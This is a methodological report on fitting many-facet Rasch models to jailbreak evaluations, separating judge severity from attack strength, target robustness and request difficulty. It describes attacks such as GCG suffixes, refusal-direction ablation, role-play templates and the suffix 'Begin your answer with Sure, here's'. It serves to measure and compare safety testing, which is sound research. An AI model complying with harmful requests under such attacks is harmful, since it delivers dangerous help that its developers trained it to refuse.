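# Many-facet Rasch models for jailbreak judges: separating judge severity from attack success

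## Why jailbreak scores depend on the judge

A many-facet Rasch model is a statistical model that treats each rating as the combined result of several factors, such as the quality of the work and the strictness of the examiner, and estimates a separate number for each. Examination boards have used such models since around 1990 to correct marks for strict and lenient examiners. Safety tests of language models have a similar problem. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get the harmful help anyway. A person or a program then has to judge whether the attempt worked, and these judges disagree.

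An *attack* is a method of rewriting a request, such as one for a fake news story, or adding text around it so that a language model, the *target model*, complies. One of the simplest attacks adds "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'" to the end of the request. The target model's output is the *response*, and a *judge* turns it into a *verdict*, here success or failure. The judge may be a person, or a classifier or language model together with its prompt, its version and the cutoff that converts a score into a yes or no. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this response as a success. Safety classifiers can disagree about it, depending on whether their categories include misinformation,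 and a human reader may see nothing that could hurt anyone.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. A *severe* judge rarely returns "success" and so produces a low ASR, while a *lenient* judge returns it readily. A severe judge therefore flags little, although in everyday speech a strict safety filter is one that flags a lot.

### Kinds of judge

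The simplest judge searches the response for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", but also "never" and "is not", so a fully compliant answer containing "never" counts as a refusal. The opposite error is more familiar. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can avoid an explicit refusal and still contain nothing useful.

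Trained classifiers replace the phrase list with a model fitted to labelled examples. Many detect toxic or unsafe text, which is not the same as detecting whether a response fulfils a harmful request. Wan and colleagues dropped a toxicity classifier after it flagged 3 of 1,040 responses, none of them among the 48 that a human had labelled successful. It missed those 48 because harmful instructions are mostly written in neutral prose. The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for jailbreak attacks, is better suited to judging attack success. It is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B that receives the response and a description of the harmful behaviour, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour.

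A prompted language model needs only instructions to serve as a judge, and these vary widely. One prompt in the comparison by Wan and colleagues is little more than a request to rate harm from 1 to 5. Another has four rules, including one that excludes vague or very short instances. Rubric scorers divide the verdict into parts. StrongREJECT gives refusals a zero and has a language model rate how convincing and specific the other responses are. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each on five levels.

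The reference labels all come from people, who also disagree. On JailbreakQR, a set of 400 labelled responses, three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, where 1 means perfect agreement. Human labelling is also slow and expensive, so it is the least common choice. In 76 papers on red teaming (adversarial testing of models), Wan and colleagues counted 39 that used a classifier, 35 that used a language model as judge, 14 that matched refusal phrases and 13 that used human annotation, often in combination.

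A judge's prompt and scoring procedure can change its results even when the underlying language model stays the same. Mu ran six judges on human-labelled responses and used the same model for the five that need a general-purpose one. On JailbreakQR, the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed successes, still ranged from 81.2% for JailbreakBench's single prompted verdict to 92.5% for JADES. The same team built JADES and JailbreakQR, so the JADES figure calls for more caution than the overall spread does, although JADES also came first on another team's dataset.

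### The criterion and its stand-in

Researchers want to know whether an attack produced the behaviour they are studying. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) represents this with a success criterion, *s*, which assigns 1 to a response that truly is the undesirable behaviour and 0 to any other. Where a company policy or a regulation defines the behaviour, *s* is roughly the ruling an expert would give. The judge, *J*, is the procedure the study actually uses to score responses. Researchers compute the attack success rate (ASR) from *J* but draw conclusions about *s*, which they generally cannot observe.

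A jailbreak score can mislead because the criterion is bad or because the judge misapplies it. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a precise but worthless criterion with an imagined study that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, but the attack success rate (ASR) would not measure safety, and no statistical treatment of the verdicts could fix the criterion.

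The other trouble is error in the judge. Let α be the true probability of success, TPR the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of true failures that it accepts. With one response per request, the expected ASR is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two equally vulnerable target models, with α = 0.5 for both, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASR is 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other. Those figures would follow if the judge accepted 76% of true successes and 16% of true failures as successes for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge is more lenient toward the second model's responses. Using the same judge throughout a study therefore does not make the comparison fair, even if its overall accuracy is high. Such model-specific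 errors occur in practice. In an earlier attack study, two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful response.

Some ASRs are not comparable for reasons unrelated to the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison that scored one attack on the best of 392 sampled responses per request and the other on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. Correcting for judge severity does not fix this problem.

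### Eight judges on the same responses

Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report an attack success rate, but only five develop their own definition of harmfulness and 23 give none. Most of the rest take a definition from earlier work or leave the definition to the judge. To see how this affects the results, Wan and colleagues held the responses fixed and changed only the judge.

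They took the 520 requests in AdvBench, the dataset that the reviewed papers reused most, and ran two attacks on Meta's open models Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that, appended to the request, makes the model more likely to comply. The other, refusal-direction ablation, changes the model's internal activations and leaves the request as it is. Eight judges rated all 2,080 responses: refusal-phrase matching, three classifiers and four different prompts to GPT-4o. The first author also labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand.

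GCG succeeded on 4.2% of the Llama-2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama-3 responses, according to the human labels. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Both extremes come from the same 520 Llama-3 responses, of which the HarmBench classifier labelled 10 successful and OpenAI's Moderation tool labelled 40. The eight judges agreed unanimously on about 89% of the GCG responses, nearly all of which were clear failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 responses that the human labelled successful. Overall agreement was therefore high even though the judges disagreed on most of the responses that determine the ASR.

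The choice of judge also changed which target model looked weaker. GCG succeeded more often on Llama-2 under the HarmBench classifier (4.4%, against 1.9% on Llama-3), but more often on Llama-3 under OpenAI Moderation (7.7%, against 3.5% on Llama-2). The human labels show no clear difference, and the other six judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other. Wan and colleagues traced both gaps to particular kinds of response. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 human-labelled successes on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which scores the response without the request, flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human had not counted as successes, and 32 of these contained refusal phrases. Most of the 32 were refusals to help with bombs or weapons, flagged because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

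The evidence for this reversal is limited. The Moderation half survives a correction for multiple tests, but the HarmBench half does not, and both rest on one annotator and only 48 successes. The choice of judge also does not change every ranking. All eight judges rate refusal-direction ablation far above GCG, though the gap ranges from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge.

Judges disagree partly because they define success differently. Wan and colleagues separate *instruction compliance*, whether the model did what the request asked, from *harmful consequence*, whether the output could cause harm. Refusal-phrase matching measures only compliance, and only loosely. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, comes closer to measuring harm, since it classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The human criterion mixes the two according to the stakes. For weapons or hacking, steps toward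 the goal count as success even if they would not work, but fake news must plausibly do harm, so obvious jokes fail. In one case, the target model agreed to give bomb-making instructions but supplied a sauce recipe, which the annotator labelled a failure. In another, Llama-3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody.

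ASR also depends on the score that counts as success. On one set of 1-to-5 scores from a single GPT-4o prompt, ASR is 4.6% if scores of 3 and above count and 1.3% if only 5 counts. Papers in the review use both kinds of threshold.

The problem is worse when each attack is scored by its own judge. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that spread a request over several messages, compares the ASR each method reported for itself with the ASR when three judges had to agree. Requiring unanimity was expected to lower the rates, but the largest drops were for FITD and CoA, the two methods with the more permissive judges. Some of the apparent differences between attacks therefore came from the scoring.

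### Odds, logits and the Rasch model

Subtracting a judge's severity from a success rate requires a scale on which subtraction makes sense. Percentages work poorly because a four-point gap is small between 50% and 54% but large between 0.3% and 4.3%, so the usual remedy is to work with odds. If success has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1−*p*), so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The natural logarithm of the odds is the *logit*. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to about −2.2, 0 and 2.2 logits. Adding one logit multiplies the odds by 2.72, which raises a probability of 50% to 73% but a probability of 1% only to 2.7%.

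In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million responses from a small Qwen model. One counted 4.4% as successes, and the other, the HarmBench classifier, counted 0.3%. The odds of success differ by a factor of 15 (2.7 logits), even though the rates differ by only about four percentage points.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch built his model of test-taking, published in 1960, on this scale. It has two facets, persons and test items. If person *n* has ability *B*ₙ and item *i* has difficulty *D*ᵢ, the probability *P* of a correct answer satisfies

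$$\log\frac{P_{ni}}{1-P_{ni}} = B_n - D_i$$

A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a person one logit more able has a 73% chance. When two people face the same item, their log-odds of success differ by (*B*₁ − *D*) − (*B*₂ − *D*) = *B*₁ − *B*₂, which doesn't depend on the item's difficulty. If the model holds, the comparison between them is therefore the same on an easy test as on a hard one.

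The many-facet Rasch model assumes that every item separates stronger from weaker candidates equally sharply, and real items often don't. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the help text for a program that fits these models, states the Rasch tradition's view that data points that disagree with the model give a distorted picture of the quantity of interest. An exam board can act on that view by rewriting a bad question. Applying it to jailbreak verdicts is riskier, because the points that fit badly may be the ones where judges apply different criteria, and a researcher would want to examine those before setting them aside.

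### The examiner problem

Rasch's two facets are enough for a multiple-choice test, but not for a test that somebody has to mark. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) starts with the example of a diving competition. Each diver performs several dives, several judges rate each dive, and the judges differ in severity and in how they use the scale. The organisers want to find the best diver regardless of which dives each diver performed and which judges rated them.

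Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, his doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, gave the model a general form for such cases. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), credits Linacre with the first comprehensive statement of the approach and notes that others had proposed adding a third facet around 1970. The version in the 1990 paper reads

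$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - F_k$$

where *C*ⱼ is the severity of judge *j* and *F*ₖ is the extra step from category *k*−1 of the rating scale up to category *k*. Everything on the right-hand side is in logits. A judge half a logit more severe than another lowers the log-odds of the higher rating by half a logit for every examinee and every item.

Linacre and colleagues applied a many-facet Rasch model to a certification exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges rated 287 examinees on 15 items, from 0 to 3. Each piece of work was rated by only one judge, but three judges split each examinee's 15 items, and the trios rotated so that chains of shared examinees and items linked all the judges. Although the judges had trained thoroughly, their estimated severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, with standard errors of about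 0.1, and a test decisively rejected the hypothesis that all fifteen were equally severe.

Correcting for judge severity made a large difference for some examinees. One scored 25 out of 45 from severe judges and another scored 33 from lenient ones, but their corrected measures were nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits. With a pass mark of 30, the raw scores would have failed the first and passed the second. Across the whole group, raw scores and corrected measures had a rank correlation of 0.976, so most examinees kept roughly the same rank. The correction mattered mainly for those near the pass mark who had severe judges.

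Eckes reviews a good deal of evidence that human raters remain far from interchangeable even after extensive training. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* concludes that correcting the marks for measured severity is more manageable than changing the judges. The case for correction seems even stronger with jailbreak judges, because a researcher can rewrite a judge's prompt but can't change the verdicts behind an ASR that someone else has already published using a fixed classifier.

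### Severity and the other kinds of disagreement

A many-facet Rasch model can estimate differences in severity between jailbreak judges and subtract them, but the question is how much of the judges' disagreement comes from severity and how much from something else. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers five rater effects, including severity, randomness, and severity that changes with whatever is under review.

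In Eckes's chapter, one pair of essay raters differed mainly in severity, while another pair also disagreed substantially about which essays were better. Raters 13 and 03 agreed on the grade for only 5 of the 21 essays they both marked. Rater 03 graded the other 16 higher, and the two raters' grades correlated at 0.66. A constant difference in severity explains most of their disagreement. Raters 01 and 14 agreed on 2 of 20 essays, and their grades correlated at only 0.21. Rater 01 was clearly more lenient, but the two would still rank the essays differently after a correction for severity.

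Some jailbreak judges seem to differ in more than severity. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation accepted 58 of the GCG responses and the human annotator accepted 48, so by their totals the two seem about equally severe. But they both accepted only 13 of the same responses, and no adjustment for severity will reconcile those verdicts. The reversal between Llama-2 and Llama-3 also suggests a difference beyond severity. If judges differed only in severity, each would shift both target models by the same number of logits, and all of them would rank the models in the same order apart from chance.

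The results for the Qwen responses are harder to interpret. Both judges accepted 0.12% of them, about 40% of what the HarmBench classifier accepted. If the two judges had ranked the responses identically and differed only in their thresholds, the more lenient one would have accepted everything that the HarmBench classifier did. Different criteria could explain the shortfall, but so could random error in either judge, which a Rasch model allows for. The overall rates from two judges are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

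As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a many-facet Rasch fit to jailbreak verdicts. The four nearest papers apply the model or a relative of it to other ratings, and none has attacks as a facet. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits the model to hate-speech ratings, with a severity for each rater. *VetScore* (2026) places the potential harm of veterinary claims and the severity of the annotators on one logit scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits human and language-model raters of summaries separately. *GIM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, uses a relative of the Rasch model that lets items differ in how sharply they discriminate, and adds a term for the judge's leniency. Its judges differed by up to 1.10 logits, about a third of the range of ability among the tested models. Switching judges shifted a model's estimated ability by up to 0.36 logits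 when the judge term was left out, and the bias that remained after including it was at most 0.06 logits.

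## Writing the model for jailbreak verdicts

A many-facet Rasch model for jailbreak verdicts needs at least four facets: the attack, the harmful request that it carries, the target model and the judge. For attack *a*, request *i*, target model *m* and judge *j*, the equation is

$$\log\frac{P_{aimjk}}{P_{aimj(k-1)}} = A_a - D_i - R_m - C_j - F_k$$

Here *P*ₐᵢₘⱼₖ is the probability that the judge puts the response in category *k* of its scale. *A* is the strength of the attack, *D* the difficulty of the request, *R* the robustness of the target model and *C* the severity of the judge. *F*ₖ is the threshold for the step up from category *k*−1 to *k*. Linacre and colleagues wrote the same equation for exams, with the examinee in place of the attack and only one difficulty term. Jailbreak data require two, one for the request and one for the target model.

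The signs are a convention, and Eckes notes in the Council of Europe chapter that an analyst could just as well measure leniency and give it a plus sign. *Rating the Raters* uses the same direction as this report, so a severe rater is reluctant to choose the more hateful category. Anyone borrowing severities from another fit should check the direction first.

Because the terms add, an attack that is one logit stronger than another keeps that advantage across all requests, target models and judges. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater’s Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) notes that, for pass/fail exams, the model assumes better students have a higher chance of passing, however severe the rater. Likewise, it assumes every jailbreak judge is more likely to mark responses from a stronger attack as successful. OpenAI's Moderation tool, which flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs,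 could easily violate this assumption. The model also assumes that all judges separate strong attacks from weak ones equally sharply, which needs a separate test.

### Success or failure

Many jailbreak judges return only success or failure. There is then a single step between categories, the threshold drops out, and the equation becomes

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = A_a - D_i - R_m - C_j$$

Suppose three attacks have strengths of +1, 0 and −1 logits, three judges have severities of −1, 0 and +1, and the values for the request and the target model are both zero. When the most lenient judge scores the strongest attack, the log-odds of a jailbreak verdict are 1 − (−1) = 2, which is a probability of 88%. The other combinations are calculated the same way.

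| Judge | Attack at +1 | Attack at 0 | Attack at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−1) | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Middle (0) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Severe (+1) | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The strongest attack under the severe judge, the middle attack under the middle judge, and the weakest attack under the lenient judge all score 50%. Three papers that each tested a different one of these pairs could all report an ASR of 50%, although the strongest and weakest attacks are two logits apart.

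The judge also changes how far apart the attacks appear. The two strongest attacks differ by 15 percentage points under the lenient judge and by 23 under the severe one, while the two weakest differ more under the lenient judge. On the logit scale, neighbouring attacks are one logit apart whichever judge scores them.

The model needs a request term even when every attack uses the same requests, because leaving it out distorts the comparison between attacks. Suppose half the requests have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of +2. Under the middle judge, the attack at +1 succeeds on 95% of the easy requests and 27% of the hard ones, an average of 61%. The attack at 0 succeeds on 88% and 12%, an average of 50%. The log-odds of 61% and 50% differ by 0.45, although the attacks differ by 1 logit on every request. An analyst who converts overall ASRs to logits will therefore understate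 the difference between attacks, by an amount that depends on the mix of requests.

### Ordered scales and their thresholds

Other judges return a point on an ordered scale. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test suite from an industry consortium, score how far a response helps someone carry out the harmful act. A response gets 0 for no help, 1 for background or common knowledge and 2 for specific, usable help. For such a scale the model gives the probability of each category. Writing η for *A* − *D* − *R* − *C* and *K* for the top category,

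$$P_k = \frac{\exp\sum_{s=1}^{k}(\eta - F_s)}{\sum_{r=0}^{K}\exp\sum_{s=1}^{r}(\eta - F_s)}$$

where the sum for category 0 is zero. With thresholds of −1 and +1 and η = 0, the three categories have probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. A judge one logit more severe lowers η to −1 and changes them to 47%, 47% and 6%. The two lower categories are now equally likely because η has reached the first threshold, and a threshold is the point at which two neighbouring categories have equal probability.

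If a study counts only a score of 2 as success, the ASR in this example falls from 21% to 6%. That is a drop of 1.4 logits, although the second judge is only one logit more severe. Severities estimated from the full 0-to-2 scores are therefore not interchangeable with severities estimated after a cutoff, and a study should state which kind it reports.

The full scale keeps information that a cutoff discards, but people may agree less about it. In a study by Maple and colleagues, nine reviewers rated 40 responses. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.88 on the final unsafe verdict, 0.63 on the 0-to-2 scale of practical help, and 0.54 on a companion scale for whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. Using both scales would require another facet for the criterion, like the one Eckes uses for essays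 that each receive three grades.

The single subscript on *F*ₖ means that all judges use the scale in the same way. Jailbreak judges often don't even share a scale: the HarmBench classifier answers yes or no, while one of the GPT-4o prompts rates harm from 1 to 5. The remedy is to give each judge its own thresholds:

$$\log\frac{P_{aimjk}}{P_{aimj(k-1)}} = A_a - D_i - R_m - C_j - F_{jk}$$

Linacre and colleagues fitted both versions to their certification exam. With personal thresholds, the judges' severities ran from −0.82 to 0.90 logits, about twice the range under common thresholds. The severe judges had given more 2s than the common scale predicted and the lenient judges more 3s, so the common scale had made the judges look more alike. The examinees' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two sets of measures. Linacre and colleagues kept the common scale,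 partly because any new judge would otherwise need a full set of thresholds as well as a severity.

Those judges had all gone through the same thorough training. Language models with different prompts share no comparable preparation, so personal thresholds look like the safer default for them, though they require more data. Eckes cites a guideline of at least 30 ratings per judge, attack or other element and at least 10 per category. With personal thresholds, each judge needs at least ten verdicts in each of its own categories. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one GPT-4o prompt gave its top score to 1.3% of responses. At that rate, a judge would have to rate about 770 responses to produce ten top scores.

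The analyst also has to choose the step on the rating scale at which to define a judge's severity. Linacre and colleagues chose the step from 2 to 3 because their judges seldom gave a 0 or a 1, and such rare ratings would have made the estimates unstable. In a jailbreak study, the most useful choice is probably the step at which a response starts to count as a success. Fitted thresholds can also come out in the wrong order, which is a sign that the categories do not work as an ordered scale.

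### Fixing the zero points

The verdicts alone do not determine the values in the equation. If every attack in the worked example gained one logit of strength and every judge gained one logit of severity, all nine percentages would stay the same. An analyst can also offset a shift in severity with a shift in robustness, or a shift in robustness with a shift in difficulty, without changing any prediction. Four facets allow three independent shifts, so the model needs one constraint on each of three facets.

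The usual constraint is to centre a facet, so that its values sum to zero. In *Noncenter facet = 1*, a page of the Facets program manual, Linacre recommends centring the measuring instruments, such as items, tasks and judges, and leaving free whatever the study sets out to measure. For jailbreaks, that means centring requests, target models and judges and leaving the attacks free. The estimates have no unique solution if two facets are free. Centring every facet forces the average log-odds to be zero, which is unrealistic for an attack like GCG that succeeds about 5% of the time.

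Thresholds need a constraint too, since raising all of them by one logit has the same effect as raising every severity by one. Eckes makes them sum to zero. If each judge has its own thresholds, each judge's set has to sum to zero. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* instead centres the summaries, the raters and the rating dimensions, so the thresholds reflect the overall level of the ratings. A success/failure model has no such thresholds, so an analyst who wants to centre all four facets has to add a constant to the equation.

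The constraints affect every individual value but preserve the differences within a facet. Suppose a fourth judge with a severity of −2 joins the three in the example. The average severity becomes −0.5, so centring raises every severity by half a logit and every attack strength with it. The attacks move from +1, 0 and −1 to +1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, although none has become more effective. An attack strength of 1.0 therefore has no meaning outside the panel of judges, requests and target models that produced it.

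### What the raw totals decide

In a Rasch model, the estimates depend on the verdicts only through simple totals. For success/failure verdicts, the logarithm of the probability of the whole dataset is

$$\sum_a S_a A_a - \sum_i S_i D_i - \sum_m S_m R_m - \sum_j S_j C_j - \sum \log\left(1+e^{\eta}\right)$$

where *S*ₐ is the number of success verdicts that attack *a* received, and the other *S* terms are the same counts for each request, target model and judge. The last sum runs over all the verdicts but contains only the parameters. Nothing else about the data enters the formula, and statisticians call such totals *sufficient*. The Winsteps help text gives the practical consequence: the best-fitting value for each attack, or for any other element, is the one at which the expected total equals the observed total.

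In a balanced design, where every attack is tried on the same requests and target models and every judge rates every response, the model can only reproduce the ranking of attacks by their total success verdicts. An attack's expected total rises with its strength along the same curve for every attack, so an attack with more success verdicts always gets a higher strength estimate. The same holds for the target models and the judges.

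The experiment by Wan and colleagues, in which eight judges rated all 2,080 responses, has this form. Fitting the model would rank the two attacks and the two target models in the same order as averaging the eight judges' ASRs. It would also give distances in logits and a test of whether the judges differ only in severity, but a team that only wants a ranking can average the ASRs.

Rankings can change when the design is incomplete, as they did in the certification exam, where only some of the judges rated each examinee. Jailbreak results from different teams are usually incomplete too, because each team picks its own judges and requests. Rankings can also change in a complete design if the model lets judges differ in sharpness, because verdicts from sharper judges then carry more weight.

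A drawback of sufficiency is that a judge's estimated severity also depends only on how many responses it accepted. A Rasch model fitted to the GCG responses would therefore give OpenAI Moderation and the human annotator similar severities, even though they mostly accepted different responses.

### Measuring the attack or the response

The equation at the start of this section measures attacks, but a judge never sees an attack as such. It rates a single response. The published fits to text ratings work at that lower level. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* gives each of 1,600 summaries its own quality and has no term for the system that wrote it, and *Rating the Raters* gives each social media comment its own score for hatefulness. The equivalent for jailbreaks is

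$$\log\frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = \theta_n - C_j - F_k$$

where θₙ measures how far response *n* goes toward success.

The choice matters because most attacks produce a mixture of responses. Suppose two judges differ by two logits on every borderline response, so that one flags 73% of them and the other 27%. If an attack yields only borderline responses, the judges' ASRs equal those rates and are also two logits apart. If another attack yields 10% borderline responses and 90% plain refusals that neither judge flags, the ASRs are 7.3% and 2.7%, which are only 1.05 logits apart.

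Each judge treated borderline responses the same way from attack to attack. An attack-level model would still find that the gap between the judges changes with the attack. This looks like a judge-by-attack interaction, but it comes from averaging over unlike responses. The distortion would be just as large if the other 90% were blatant successes that both judges accepted.

Real jailbreak data can closely resemble the second attack. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, most of the GCG responses were failures that all eight judges rejected. In a response-level model, a response that every judge rejects has no finite estimate and adds nothing to the comparison of judges. The severity estimates would come from the 112 disputed responses.

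Attack-level models also overstate their precision. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) shows that the standard many-facet model treats several ratings of one answer as independent evidence about the examinee. As raters are added, the examinee's measure appears to become infinitely precise, although the examinee has answered no more questions. Simulations it cites found standard errors that were too small with as few as two raters per answer. For an attack with 520 responses and eight judges, the model would count 4,160 independent pieces of evidence. If the judges always agreed, seven of the eight would add nothing, and the standard error would be too small by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

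Patz and colleagues propose a two-stage alternative. Each answer first receives an unobserved "ideal rating", which depends on the examinee and the item through an ordinary Rasch-type model. Each rater then has a table in which each row gives the probabilities of the observed ratings for one ideal rating. The most likely entry in a row shows the rater's severity, and the spread of the row shows unreliability. When the only ratings are success and failure, a jailbreak judge's table reduces to the TPR and FPR in the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, which are the shares of true successes and of true failures that the judge labels as successes. Adding raters can't reduce the standard errors below those of a study in which the ideal ratings were known.

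Another option keeps the response-level equation and adds a second one to explain the responses:

$$\theta_n = A_a - D_i - R_m + e_n$$

*e*ₙ is the variation that remains among responses with the same attack, request and target model. This version provides an attack strength and compares judges on individual responses. Its weakness is that software commonly assumes *e*ₙ has a bell-shaped distribution, while target models often either refuse or comply, with little in between. The discrete ideal ratings probably suit that pattern better. Neither version recovers the truth from the verdicts alone, because judges can share a mistake, and Patz and colleagues describe an estimated ideal rating as a kind of consensus among the raters.

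An attack-level fit is still a reasonable first look at a large dataset, but its standard errors need correcting. Before reporting that a judge favours a particular attack, an analyst should check that the effect also appears in a response-level fit.

### The unattacked request as a baseline

An ASR also includes successes that the attack did not cause, because target models sometimes comply with a harmful request in its plain form. The simplest way to account for them is to treat "no attack" as another level of the attack facet, with its own strength. An attack's strength minus this baseline is then the log-odds that the attack adds. Setting the baseline to zero also gives the scale a more meaningful origin than the average attack strength, which depends on the attacks a study includes. The requests can then be the free facet, with the target models and the judges centred as before.

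The MLCommons benchmark collects the data this requires. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests, 24 from each of 11 harm categories, to eight open-weight models, both plain and under attack. One automated panel of language models judged the responses. Across the eleven reported attacks, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap.

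Comparing each attack with the baseline of plain requests shows how much the attack itself adds. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, about 1.5 logits above the baseline. Attacks that encode the request, perturb its wording or try to override the model's instructions did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, only 0.1 to 0.3 logits above the baseline.

The paired results also test the assumption that an attack adds the same number of logits to every request. The table shows results for five of the eleven categories, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

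| Category of harm | Plain | Under attack | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 2.54 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 1.75 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 1.15 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | −0.17 |

If the terms added, the last column would be roughly constant. It ranges from −0.17 to 2.54, so the attacks seem to help far more with requests that models normally refuse. Some of the spread is noise. The plain rate for violent crimes comes from 3 unsafe responses out of 192 (24 requests to each of eight models), and two more would have cut the gap from 2.54 to 2.01 logits. The rates also pool models of different robustness, and the requests are not a random sample of each category. Even so, chance probably can't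 explain a range this wide, and a model for these data should let attack strength vary with the category of harm. Eckes shows how to do this with examinee gender, by adding one term for the group and another for the combination of group and rater. Here the second term would be for the combination of category and attack.

Three of the eight target models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. The equation allows a negative difference, but its meaning is unclear. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the transformed request or recognised the attack, or that the judge may have failed to decode a disguised response. The first two explanations concern the target model and the third concerns the judge, but the benchmark's results don't distinguish among them.

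Judge error could also distort the comparison as a whole. On a calibration set of 859 human-labelled responses, the automated judge flagged 37.9% of the safe responses and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. If those error rates held in the benchmark, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues would give an expected unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even if every response were safe. The reported rates are 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the calibration set, and its leniency evidently depends on the kind of response. If it is also more lenient toward attacked responses than plain ones, every attack's measured strength partly reflects that difference in leniency.

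With a single judge, an analyst can't detect such a shift from the verdicts alone. If several judges rate both the plain and the attacked responses, the analyst can check whether they agree on the gap, but can't detect an error they all share without human labels. The baseline also has to allow as many attempts per request as the attack does.

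## Collecting verdicts so that attacks and judges can be separated

Before collecting verdicts, an analyst has to decide what counts as one judge, because the Rasch model gives each judge a single severity. A person is clearly one judge, but changing an automated judge's underlying model, prompt or cutoff creates a new judge that needs its own severity term.

The cutoff is the easiest part of a judge to overlook. In *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending against attacks like GCG, GPT-4o scores responses from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as a success. JADES, the judge that did best in the comparison by Mu, uses a cutoff of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses a model that labels responses as harmful, partial, refusal or confused, where "confused" means that the target model failed to understand the request. The main ASR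 counts harmful and partial responses, and a second ASR counts only the harmful ones. These two rules define two different judges, even though the model and prompt are the same. The researchers chose the main rule after seeing the judge's results, which could have let them pick the rule that gave the more convenient ASR. Fixing the cutoff in advance is safer, and keeping the original label or score lets anyone apply a different cutoff later without calling the model again.

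### How much the prompt matters

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve judge prompts that all define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. The prompts differ in whether they ask for a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment and in whether they give the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations has three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six target models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests with all twelve prompts.

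The harmful rate for one target model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, a difference of 24.2 percentage points, or about 1.4 logits. Most of the variation came from wording rather than from the structure or the persona. Among the claim-by-claim prompts with a persona, the one introducing the judge as an "expert in AI safety assessment" gave 13.3%, while the one introducing a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave 33.3%. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from this experiment which prompt is more accurate.

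The prompts probably differ in more than severity. The harmful rate varied across prompts by 39.6 points on copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. A severity estimated on HarmBench would therefore depend heavily on the benchmark's share of copyright requests.

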